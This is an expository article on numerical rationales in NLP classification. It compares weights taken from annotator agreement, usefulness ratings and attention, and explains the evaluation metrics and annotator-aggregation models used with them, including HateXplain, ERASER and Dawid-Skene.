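# Numerical rationales: giving text spans graded weights by annotator agreement, usefulness ratings and attention

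## What a numerical rationale is

In natural language processing, a rationale is the words or spans of a text that someone offers as the reason for the text's label. For a film review labelled "positive", the rationale might be a few phrases of praise. Researchers use rationales to train classifiers (programs that assign labels to texts), to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, and to show readers why a system gave its answer.

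Most rationales are binary. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is either marked (1) or not (0). A numerical rationale gives a graded weight to each token or to each span of one or more consecutive tokens. Many papers call numerical rationales "soft" and binary ones "hard".

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced asking annotators to highlight the reasons for a label. They wanted to get more information from each document that a person had already read. A program given only a long review and the label "positive" has to work out which of several thousand features made the review positive, and highlights narrow the search. One of the three authors marked rationales in 1,800 film reviews, about 8.5 per review. Under the guidelines, annotators were to highlight the most important words and phrases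 that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it. They were to mark enough to give convincing support, without going out of their way to mark everything.

To train on these marks, Zaidan and colleagues deleted one highlighted phrase at a time and required the classifier to be less sure of the label on the shortened review than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zaidan and colleagues acknowledged that their method simplified matters by giving every highlight the same importance.

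Their annotators also differed in thoroughness. On a smaller sample, four people averaged between 5 and 11 rationales per review. The most thorough annotator's marks overlapped 80% of the sparest annotator's rationales, but the sparest annotator's marks overlapped only 40% of the most thorough one's. An annotator may therefore have left a phrase unmarked because they thought it irrelevant or because they never got round to it. Zaidan and colleagues attributed this to limited patience, sloppiness and a preference for some kinds of evidence, and *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) later treated the choice of rationales as partly random. If it is, one person's set of marks is only one of the sets they might have produced, which is a reason to collect and count several people's marks.

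### Three routes to a number

The survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to obtain weights, one of which is to count annotators' marks. If 70% of annotators mark "great", the word gets a weight of 0.7. Combining several people's marks on one text into a single rationale is called aggregation, and the survey's example is *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of social media posts with labels for hate speech. Each annotator makes only yes-or-no choices, so the graded weights come from the tally.

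Another method is to ask new people how useful existing rationales are, as Ramírez and colleagues did in 2019. Here the raters do give grades, but to spans that someone else selected.

The remaining option is for a machine learning system to assign the weights. The survey's example is attention, which Bao and colleagues used in 2018. A model takes a weighted average of its internal representations of the tokens, and a token's attention weight is its share in that average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several other families of methods that give each token one importance score, including methods that delete or mask a word and record the change in the output, and methods that use the gradient of the output with respect to the input. These scores can be any real number, including negative numbers, and need not sum to a fixed total.

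### One sentence and three meanings of 0.6

The example sentence "The plot drags but the acting is great" has the label positive. Five annotators mark the words that justify the label, and their sets are {great}, {acting, great}, {acting, is, great}, {acting, great} and {but, great}. The agreement share of a token is the fraction of annotators who marked it. The last column below holds made-up attention weights, chosen so that the weight of "acting" equals its agreement share of 0.6.

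| Token | Annotators who marked it | Agreement share | Attention weight (imaginary model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| plot | 0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| drags | 0 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| but | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| the | 0 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| acting | 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| is | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| great | 5 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Total | 10 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

As an agreement share, 0.6 means that three of the five annotators included "acting". It doesn't show how strongly any of them felt, or why the other two left it out. Those two may have thought it was irrelevant or that "great" was enough.

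A usefulness rating of 0.6 would mean that raters found the word fairly helpful for reaching the right label. For example, if they chose the third of five steps from "useless" to "very useful", the rating would be 3/5, or 0.6.

As an attention weight, 0.6 means that the model's representation at "acting" received 60% of the weight in its average. A model can compute this weight for a sentence that no person has read.

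The scales differ too. Agreement shares are independent fractions, so if another annotator had marked "acting", its share would have gone up without lowering any other token's. All eight tokens could have a share of 1.0. The total of 2.0 in the table is the average number of tokens each person marked.

Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a model that puts 0.6 on "acting" has only 0.4 left for the other seven tokens. It cannot match the annotators' weights of 1.0 on "great" and 0.6 on "acting". The meaning of an attention weight also depends on text length. The average weight is 0.125 in this sentence and 0.005 in a 200-token review, so a weight of 0.1 is below average in the sentence but twenty times the average in the review. An agreement share of 0.1 means that one annotator in ten marked the token, regardless of text length.

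Usefulness ratings are ordered categories. "Very useful" ranks above "useful", but nobody has measured the distance between them, so the conversion to numbers is a convention. Dividing by 5 turned the middle step into 0.6, while rescaling so that the lowest step is 0 and the highest is 1 would turn it into 0.5. "Twice as useful" has no clear meaning on such a scale, unlike twice as many annotators or twice as much attention.

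Aggregation can also produce a binary rationale, with a cut-off determining which tokens are kept. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) made two binary versions of the *HateXplain* marks, one with the tokens that any annotator chose and one with only those that all annotators chose. For the example sentence, these rules give {but, acting, is, great} and {great}. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a threshold of half the annotators, which gives {acting, great}.

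### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways a rationale can be good. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, giving the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

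Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users of this system would do well because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, which would be the correct ones. Yet the highlights have no connection to what the model computed, so good performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. Users' approval is not evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and leaves something out, so they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

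In experiments, plausibility usually means how closely a model's rationale matches the tokens that people marked. A rationale that matches more closely can still be less convincing. A reader might well find "acting is great" a more convincing highlight than "acting" and "great" highlighted separately, although only one annotator in five marked "is".

Sun adds another property, utility, which is whether an explanation actually helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A usefulness rating is similar, but it records a rater's opinion of how much a span would help, and that opinion may be wrong.

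Agreement shares and usefulness ratings come from people who may never have worked with a model, so they can serve as a standard for plausibility but are not evidence of what any model used. Attention weights come from inside a model, so they could be a faithful rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that they are, because a method that seems transparent by design still has to pass the same tests as any other.

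### How researchers score rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales so that researchers could compare methods on common terms. Most of the measures in later sections come from this benchmark. Token F1, intersection-over-union F1 and AUPRC assess plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with human marks. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency assess faithfulness and, in their basic form, need no human marks.

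**Token F1** combines precision, the fraction of tokens picked by the model that people also marked, and recall, the fraction of tokens marked by people that the model also picked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if the human rationale is {acting, great}, the tokens that at least half of the annotators marked, and a model picks {acting, is, great}, then precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and token F1 is 0.8.

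**Intersection-over-union F1** (IOU F1) compares spans. The intersection over union of two spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if this value exceeds 0.5 for any human span, and then compute F1 from the matches. The measure is meant to allow for small differences at the edges of a phrase, but it can be harsh on short texts. In the example, the model's rationale is one span of three tokens, and the human rationale is two spans of one token each. The overlap with each human span is 1/3, so nothing matches and IOU F1 is 0, although the same prediction scored 0.8 on token F1. Comparing the two rationales as whole sets of tokens would have given 2/3, which counts as a match.

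**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, accepts graded weights from the model. It adds tokens one at a time, from highest weight to lowest, and computes precision and recall after each. With the imaginary model's attention weights, "acting" comes first (precision 1, recall 1/2), then "drags" (precision 1/2, recall 1/2), then "great" (precision 2/3, recall 1). Weighting precision by each rise in recall and summing gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The score depends only on the order of the weights, so a weight of 0.3 on "acting" instead of 0.6 would give the same score if the ranking stayed the same.

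**Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is missing from the text. **Sufficiency** is the fall when the rationale is all that remains. If x is the text, r the rationale and m(x) the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "The plot drags but the acting is great", 0.30 for "The plot drags but the", and 0.95 for "acting is great". For the rationale "acting is great", comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A high value is good because it means the model's confidence depended on those words. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, and for this measure low values are good. At zero, the model is as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. A positive value means the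 other words increased the model's confidence in the label, and a negative value means they lowered it, as the complaint about the plot does here.

Both measures rely on feeding the model text with words deleted. Nobody would write "The plot drags but the" in a review, so a drop in confidence could come from the broken grammar as much as from the missing evidence. Zaidan and colleagues noticed this problem in 2007 and suggested replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. Kamp and colleagues tried both and got similar scores, which is somewhat reassuring, although a sentence full of placeholders is also unnatural. Kamp and colleagues also argue that sufficiency is better understood as a measure of how much the surrounding context affects the prediction, and that on its own it supports only relative comparisons.

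Graded weights also require a decision about which tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues remove the k tokens with the highest weights, where k is the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. The five annotators marked two tokens each on average, so with k = 2 the imaginary model's rationale becomes {acting, drags}, which leaves out "great". To depend less on a single cut-off, they also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison of measures a newer variant that needs no cut-off, because it disturbs each token's representation according to its weight.

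None of the ERASER measures compares two sets of graded weights, because even AUPRC needs yes-or-no human marks. For comparing graded weights, Herrewijnen and colleagues mention mean absolute error, correlation coefficients and measures of rank agreement. The choice of measure matters when the two sets of weights are on different scales. If a model's attention weights were exactly half the annotators' shares (0.5 on "great", 0.3 on "acting", 0.1 each on "but" and "is"), the correlation would be 1, but the mean absolute error would be 0.125, only because attention weights must sum to 1.

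## Weights from the share of annotators who marked a word

### The case for counting

Annotators only decide whether to mark each word, and the word's weight is the share who marked it, so nobody has to judge whether "acting" matters 60% as much as "great". This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where one person's "fairly important" is another's "very important". Anyone can also check the weight against the raw marks.

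Counting also evens out some of the randomness in what people highlight. If each annotator has a probability p of marking a given word, the share among n annotators estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.6, the standard error is 0.28 with three annotators, 0.22 with five and 0.10 with 25. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so most published agreement shares are rough estimates.

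Marking a text takes fairly little extra time once someone has read it, though the amount depends on the task. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic and to paste in a supporting excerpt of two or three sentences. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. In the film review study by Zaidan and colleagues, however, rationales doubled the annotation time. Highlighting every telling phrase in a long review is more work than pasting one passage, and agreement shares require several people to do that highlighting for each text.

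Researchers used counts as weights before anyone collected annotator rationales. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, introduced the Pyramid method for scoring summaries. Several people summarise the same source, and annotators identify the pieces of content in those summaries. Each piece's weight is the number of summaries that express it. If all four people who summarise a source mention that a bridge collapsed, that fact has a weight of 4, while a detail that only one person included has a weight of 1. A new summary's score is the total weight of its content divided by the highest total possible for the same number of pieces. A summary containing pieces with weights 4, 2 and 1 has a total of 7, and if the three heaviest pieces have weights 4, 3 and 3, its score is 7/10.

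Neither the summary writers nor the annotators of a rationale grade anything. The Pyramid method matches content by meaning, so two people who express the same fact in different words both add to its weight. Agreement shares, however, count how many annotators marked the token at each position. If a review praises the acting twice and half the annotators highlight each passage, both passages get 0.5, even if every annotator thought the praise was decisive.

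### Four rules for combining the marks

The mean keeps the agreement shares as they are. Three other common rules turn them into a binary rationale. The "and" rule keeps the words that every annotator marked ({great} in the example sentence), the majority rule keeps those that at least half marked ({acting, great}), and the "or" rule keeps those that anyone marked ({but, acting, is, great}).

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, called the "and" rule conservative and the "or" rule lenient. They objected to the mean because it gives all annotators equal importance, although people from different backgrounds may read hate speech differently. But their two alternatives also treat annotators equally, since any annotator can exclude a word under "and" or include one under "or". Giving some annotators more influence requires modeling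 them individually.

Because any annotator can veto a word, "and" can leave no rationale at all, as Tsukamoto and Li point out in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*. In the example sentence, this would happen if the first annotator marked "acting" instead of "great". Both words would then have a share of 0.8, so "and" would drop them both. "Or" keeps even words that only one person chose, which Tsukamoto and Li warn may be unreliable.

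Both problems get worse as the number of annotators grows. If annotators choose independently, a word that nine readers in ten would mark has a 73% chance of being kept under "and" with three annotators, but only a 35% chance with ten. A word that one reader in five would mark has a 49% chance of being kept under "or" with three annotators and an 89% chance with ten. Adding annotators therefore makes "and" rationales shorter and "or" rationales longer, even if people's opinions stay the same. The mean instead settles towards the proportion of readers who would mark the word.

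Majority voting is more stable, but ties matter when there are few annotators. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* counts only the annotators who supplied a rationale and keeps a token if at least 50% of them marked it. When two people supplied rationales, one mark is enough, so the rule is equivalent to "or", whereas requiring more than 50% would make it equivalent to "and". Muscato and colleagues use a Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, with two annotators for every comment, so the treatment of ties determines whether a token is kept whenever the annotators disagree on it.

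The rules can keep very different numbers of words from the same post. Muscato and colleagues reproduce a post from *HateXplain* that attacks people who support immigration. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and only one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The "and" rule therefore keeps four words, the majority rule six and the "or" rule nine.

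The one annotator who marked "idiot" had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech. The word is good evidence that the post is insulting, but weaker evidence that it attacks a protected group. Its share of 1/3 may therefore reflect disagreement about the label more than about which words support a given label, but we cannot distinguish the two from the share alone.

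Tsukamoto and Li also propose a way to avoid committing to one rule. On each pass through the training data, their program picks "and", "or" or majority at random for each post and uses the resulting rationale. They leave out the mean so that every rationale is binary. With three annotators, however, a word's weight over many passes still averages out to the share of annotators who marked it, because a word with three marks is in the rationale under all three rules, a word with two marks under two of them, and a word with one mark only under "or".

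### From marks to reference attention in HateXplain

Much of the work on agreement shares uses the *HateXplain* dataset, which contains 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. The researchers found the posts by searching for words on lists of hateful and offensive terms. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and selected 253 of the 621 people who took part in a pilot.

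Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. All three chose different labels for 919 posts, which the researchers dropped from their experiments. If the majority judged a post hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per post, while posts in the whole dataset averaged 23.4 tokens.

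Two or three people highlighted words in each post, so a word that one person marked has a share of 0.5 in some posts and 0.33 in others. The researchers tried to get highlights from the people who had labelled the post but couldn't always do so, so some of the marks come from people explaining a label that others had chosen.

The researchers wanted to use these marks as reference attention, a target that a model's attention weights learn to match during training. Attention weights sum to 1 and agreement shares don't, so the shares need rescaling. Dividing each share by the total would be the simplest way. *HateXplain* instead averages the annotators' marks and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. With a temperature τ, the usual formula for the weight of token i with share s is:

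weight(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ), summing over all tokens j in the text

The table applies both methods to the example sentence, with temperatures of 1 and 0.2 chosen for illustration.

| Token | Agreement share | Share divided by total | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| acting | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
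| is | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| The, plot, drags, the (together) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of τ = 1, the four words that nobody marked get more weight in total than "great", which everybody marked. This is because the softmax makes the ratio between two words' weights exp(difference/τ), where the difference is between their shares and is at most 1. At τ = 1, a word that everybody marked therefore gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a word that nobody marked.

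In longer texts, the unmarked words take up even more of the weight. If every annotator marks the same five tokens in a 23-token post and no others, those five share only 43% of the weight at τ = 1 but 98% at τ = 0.2. *HateXplain* notes that marked and unmarked tokens could end up with similar weights, and it adds the temperature to concentrate the weight on the rationale.

A low temperature also increases the relative differences in weight between the marked words. The share of annotators who marked "acting" is 60% of the share who marked "great", but at τ = 0.2 its weight is only 14% of the weight of "great". At τ = 0.05, "great" would take more than 99.9% of the weight, which is close to the result of the "and" rule for this sentence. The researchers tuned the temperature on validation data and chose the best settings by how well the model classified posts, so the reference attention depends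 on the classifier's performance as well as on what annotators marked.

For posts labelled normal, the target is uniform, so every token in an eight-token post would get 0.125. Annotators didn't highlight anything in these posts, which make up about two-fifths of the posts with a majority label. The softmax gives the same uniform result whenever all the shares are zero. Combining the annotators' marks with "and" before the softmax would therefore give a hateful post the same target as a normal one if no word was marked by all of its annotators.

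The recipe averages the marks on words but decides the label by majority vote, which discards any dissenting vote. If only one of three annotators marks a word, the word gets a weight of 1/3, whereas a majority vote would give it 0. Muscato and colleagues average the labels too, so a post that two annotators call offensive and one calls normal has a label of 0.67 offensive and 0.33 normal. They argue that variation in marks reflects people's different perspectives, and that a single majority view risks silencing those best placed to notice subtle harm.

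### Weighting annotators by reliability

The mean gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Kutlu and colleagues expect accurate annotators to pick similar passages, so they filter judgments by how much their rationales overlap before combining the remaining labels.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method. It assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody observes directly, and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. For rationales, the items are tokens, and the true answer is whether a token belongs to the rationale. Each annotator then has two rates, the probability of marking a token that belongs and the probability of marking one that doesn't. The method estimates the answers and the rates together:

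1. Start with a guess at the probability that each token belongs, such as its agreement share.
2. Compare each annotator's marks with these probabilities to estimate the annotator's two rates, along with the overall proportion of tokens that belong.
3. Use the rates to recompute the probability that each token belongs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose that a quarter of all tokens belong to the rationale, and that every annotator marks 80% of the tokens that belong and 5% of those that don't. The odds that "acting" belongs start at 1 to 3. Each mark multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each omission by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. "Acting" has three marks and two omissions, so the odds become about 60 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The same calculation gives "but" and "is" a probability of 0.01 each.

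The two words would get different probabilities if the annotators differed in reliability. Suppose the third annotator, the only one to mark "is", highlights freely and marks 90% of the tokens that belong but also 30% of those that don't. Suppose the fifth annotator, the only one to mark "but", is cautious and marks 80% of the tokens that belong and just 1% of those that don't. The probability for "is" falls to 0.002, and the probability for "but" rises to 0.03. Both are still low, but the probability for "but" is 18 times that for "is", even though the same share of annotators marked each word.

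A probability of 0.98 for "acting" means that the token almost certainly belongs in the rationale, provided that each token either belongs or doesn't and that the assumed error rates are right. It doesn't mean that 98% of people would mark the word. As more annotators are added, the agreement share approaches the proportion of people who would mark the word, while the probability in this model approaches 0 or 1. If six out of ten annotators had marked "acting", its share would still be 0.6, but its probability would be above 0.999.

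The rates in the example are made up, and eight tokens would be far too few to estimate them. Researchers need many texts from each annotator, or a simpler model with fewer rates. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, compare several models. The simplest uses a single accuracy for each annotator, which works badly when one answer dominates, as "not marked" does in most rationales. If the true rationale of the example sentence is {acting, great}, an annotator who marks nothing is right about six of the eight tokens and so looks 75% accurate. Dawid and Skene's separate rates show that this annotator never marks a token that belongs in the rationale.

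### Bayesian models for whole spans

The Dawid-Skene model treats each token separately, but people usually highlight phrases. The third annotator marked "acting is great", probably as one phrase, but the model counts "is" as an independent decision to mark a weak word. Simpson and Gurevych designed a model in which an annotator's choice for one token depends on their choice for the token before it.

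The model uses three labels for each token: B for the beginning of a span, I for a later token inside it and O for a token outside any span. "Acting is great" becomes B, I, I if it is one span, while "acting" and "great" as separate spans become B, O, B. For each annotator, the model estimates

p(current label | annotator's previous label, true current label)

If an annotator tends to make spans too long, the model can learn that they often write I after another I even when the true label is O. It then treats their I on an extra word, such as "is" in the middle of a phrase, as weak evidence that the word belongs in the span. With three labels, the model has to estimate 27 probabilities per annotator, compared with nine in a Dawid-Skene model, so it needs more data.

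Simpson and Gurevych combine this with a model of the true labels. The model includes the probability of each word under each label and the probability that one label follows another, which is near zero for I directly after O. They give the unknown rates prior distributions, which make the estimates less extreme for annotators who labelled only a few texts. The program alternates between estimating the labels and the rates, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but also tracks uncertainty about the rates.

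Each token gets a probability for each of the labels B, I and O. The probabilities for B and I add up to the probability that the token belongs to a span, which can serve as its weight in a numerical rationale. The program can also find the most probable sequence of labels for the whole text, which gives a binary rationale.

Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on three crowdsourced datasets with known correct spans. Annotators had marked names of people, places and organisations in news; descriptions of patients in medical trials; and arguments for or against a topic. In the table, the first number is F1 against the correct spans, in percent. The number in brackets is log loss, where lower is better. It measures the quality of the probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

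| Method | Names | Trial patients | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.4 (6.24) | 64.3 (2.55) | 34.8 (14.03) |
| Dawid-Skene | 74.4 (2.80) | 68.7 (0.44) | 47.4 (0.97) |
| Dawid-Skene with prior distributions | 74.4 (0.49) | 68.9 (0.27) | 46.4 (0.85) |
| Sequential model | 77.4 (0.65) | 72.8 (0.53) | 60.1 (3.26) |

Majority voting failed mainly by omission, missing 1,775 names completely, compared with 686 for the sequential model, though the sequential model marked more spans that contained no name (357 against 100). The sequential model's gain over majority voting was largest for arguments, which have the longest spans, averaging 17.5 tokens. But that test set had only 100 items, and the best single annotator scored 60.0, about the same as the sequential model. Much of the gain on arguments therefore came from avoiding errors that majority voting had introduced.

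The sequential model found the best spans on all three datasets, which is a reason to prefer it for binary rationales. For numerical rationales, the quality of the probabilities matters more, and a simpler model, the version of Dawid-Skene with prior distributions, had the lowest log loss on all three datasets. For arguments, its log loss was about a quarter of the sequential model's.

The probabilities also depend on the assumption that annotators make errors independently. Simpson and Gurevych acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since all the annotators read the same text, but note that violating it seldom changes which label is most probable. Violations are therefore a bigger problem for graded rationales, which use the probability itself as the weight, than for binary ones. If three annotators all marked "acting" because of the same habit, the model would count their marks as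 three separate pieces of evidence, and the resulting weight of 0.98 would be too high even though "acting" might still be the right choice.

Whether "Paris" in a news story refers to a place usually has a correct answer that experts can supply. But a rationale for hate speech may have no single correct answer, in which case an annotator whose marks differ from everyone else's is not necessarily making mistakes. A reliability model will still estimate high error rates for that annotator and give their marks less weight. The plain mean would count those marks in full, as it would careless ones.

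## Weights from ratings of usefulness

If all five annotators had marked both "acting" and "great", both words would have an agreement share of 1.0, even if every annotator thought "great" mattered far more. Annotators can record that difference directly by rating how useful each word is.

A rating question can also specify a purpose. Annotators told to mark words that justify a label must decide what justification means, whereas raters asked "How much would this passage help a reader choose the right label?" judge the passage's effect on a reader. That effect may be harmful, since highlighting "The plot drags" in the example sentence could push a hurried reader towards "negative", the wrong label. Nobody marked that phrase, so its words have a share of 0, as does the "the" before "acting". A rater could distinguish the two by calling the phrase misleading and "the" useless.

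Rating also yields more information per person, because a single rater can give a span any grade on the scale, but that grade is only one person's opinion.

### Rating formats

Many rating forms use ordered categories with a description of each. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), three annotators rated rationales from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, among other criteria. Under the guidelines, a rationale got a 1 if it severely contradicted itself, for example by placing an invention in hardware circuits and later calling it pure software. Such descriptions help raters use each grade in the same way, but they don't make the steps between grades equal.

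Numeric scales, such as 0 to 10, often have labels only at the two ends. They allow finer distinctions, but two raters who find a span equally useful may give it different scores, such as 6 and 8.

Comparisons avoid this problem because nobody assigns a grade. Raters see two passages and choose the more useful one, much as judges did when Strout and colleagues (2019) compared explanations taken from attention. A standard way to turn the choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each passage i a score u(i) such that

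p(raters prefer i to j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

If 80% of raters prefer "great" to "acting", the two words' scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the scale has no zero point. Raters have to pick a passage even if every passage in the text is useless.

Comparing every pair among eight words takes 28 questions. Best-worst scaling needs fewer questions because it shows raters four words at a time and asks which is most useful and which is least useful. Each answer settles the order of five of the six pairs, all but the pair of middle words. A word's score is the number of times raters chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it.

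With ordered categories, the researcher has to choose a number for each grade, and different choices that keep the same order can rank passages differently. Suppose the grades are "misleading", "no help", "some help" and "great help". Passage A gets "misleading" from one rater and "great help" from another, while passage B gets "no help" from both. If the grades count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, A averages 1.5 and ranks above B, which averages 1. But if a misleading highlight does serious damage, −3, 0, 1 and 2 might be better numbers. A then averages −0.5 and ranks below B, which averages 0.

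In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model that estimates the distances between grades from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It assumes that each rater senses importance on a continuous scale and picks a grade according to which thresholds that sense falls between. The model estimates these thresholds, so the step from 1 to 2 can be longer or shorter than the step from 6 to 7. It also allows for participants who give high grades to everything. Such a model needs a lot of data, and they fitted their main one to 7,442 ratings.

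Sometimes raters grade spans but the rationale needs a weight for each token. The simplest rule gives every token the grade of its span, so if "acting is great" gets the top grade, "is" gets it too. Rating words separately avoids this, but without "great" beside it, "acting" tells a reader almost nothing about whether the review is positive.

### Relative utility in summarisation

Summarisation researchers were using graded judgments several years before Zaidan and colleagues collected annotator rationales. For *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* (2000), Radev, Jing and Budzikowska asked judges to score each sentence in a group of news articles from 0 (irrelevant to the topic) to 10 (essential). The scores measure importance to a topic, not usefulness for choosing a label, but the same method can be applied to rationales.

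Radev and colleagues wanted to give credit for near misses. In their example, the four best sentences in an article have utility scores of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a summary may contain two sentences. The ideal summary has the top two, for a total of 19. One system picks the sentences scored 10 and 8, and another picks those scored 8 and 7. Counting matches with the ideal summary gives the systems 50% and 0%, while dividing their total utility by the ideal total gives 18/19 (95%) and 15/19 (79%).

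The same arithmetic can measure agreement between judges. In another of their examples, three judges score four sentences, and each judge's best summary is the two sentences that judge scored highest.

| Sentence | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Judge 1 picks sentences 1 and 2, which are worth 13 points to Judge 3. Judge 3's own choice, sentences 2 and 4, is worth 17, so Judge 1 achieves 13/17, or 0.76, of Judge 3's utility. Averaged over all pairs of judges, the figure is 0.84. That sounds high, but two sentences picked at random would average 0.73, because most sentences are worth something to everyone. Radev and colleagues therefore rescale a system's score S, using the random score R and the judges' score J:

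D = (S − R) / (J − R)

A system no better than chance gets 0, and one that does as well as the judges gets 1.

The high floor also appeared in real data when Radev, Lam and colleagues' *Evaluation challenges in large-scale document summarization* (2003) tested the method on a large collection of Hong Kong news. When judges each chose a fifth of the text, only about 38% of one judge's sentences were also in another's summary, but judges achieved 83% of each other's utility. Random summaries achieved 71%, so most of the 83% requires no judgment. The grades still show that judges who choose different sentences often value each other's choices.

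Grades also changed which method looked better. At the same length, taking the opening sentences beat a summarisation program called MEAD when the researchers counted shared sentences (0.447 against 0.351), but MEAD was slightly ahead on utility (0.79 against 0.77).

Adding up scores can count the same information twice, because two sentences can each be essential and say the same thing. Once a summary reports that a court found a man guilty of murder, a second sentence reporting the verdict adds little. In the original study, the researchers also collected five further judgments of each sentence, one from each judge, on whether another sentence already contained its information. At least one form of repetition was found in 80 sentences, but four or more judges agreed on the repetition in only 24 of them. The judges agreed much more on importance than on overlap. Usefulness ratings for rationales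 have the same problem if raters see spans one at a time. Two phrases that give the age of a study's participants could both be rated "very useful", although a reader needs only one.

The scoring was also slow. The corpus had 558 sentences, and judges took between six and ten hours each. Radev and colleagues called the work time-consuming and frustrating for the judges.

### Testing rated highlights on new readers

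A rater who calls a passage useful is predicting that it will help someone. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested such predictions by giving rated highlights to new readers and measuring the readers' performance.

The readers were crowd workers who had to answer one question about each text. For 135 abstracts of scientific papers, the question was whether the study involved people aged 60 or over. For another 150, it was whether the study involved technology for online social interaction, and for 400 Amazon reviews, whether the product was a book.

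Ramírez and colleagues first had workers answer the questions and highlight their reasons, which produced 2,722 highlights. Two researchers then graded them:

- **Bad:** the highlight could lead a worker to the wrong decision.
- **Neutral:** it gives no information for the decision.
- **Suboptimal:** it could help, but other passages in the text are more suitable.
- **Good:** it holds enough information to help a worker decide correctly.

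The two researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistent their ratings were. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.87 for the question about older adults, 0.72 for the question about technology and 0.66 for the Amazon reviews. The few disagreements were between neighbouring grades, either bad and neutral or suboptimal and good. The researchers had first worked through a fifth of each dataset together to settle their criteria, so untrained raters would probably agree less.

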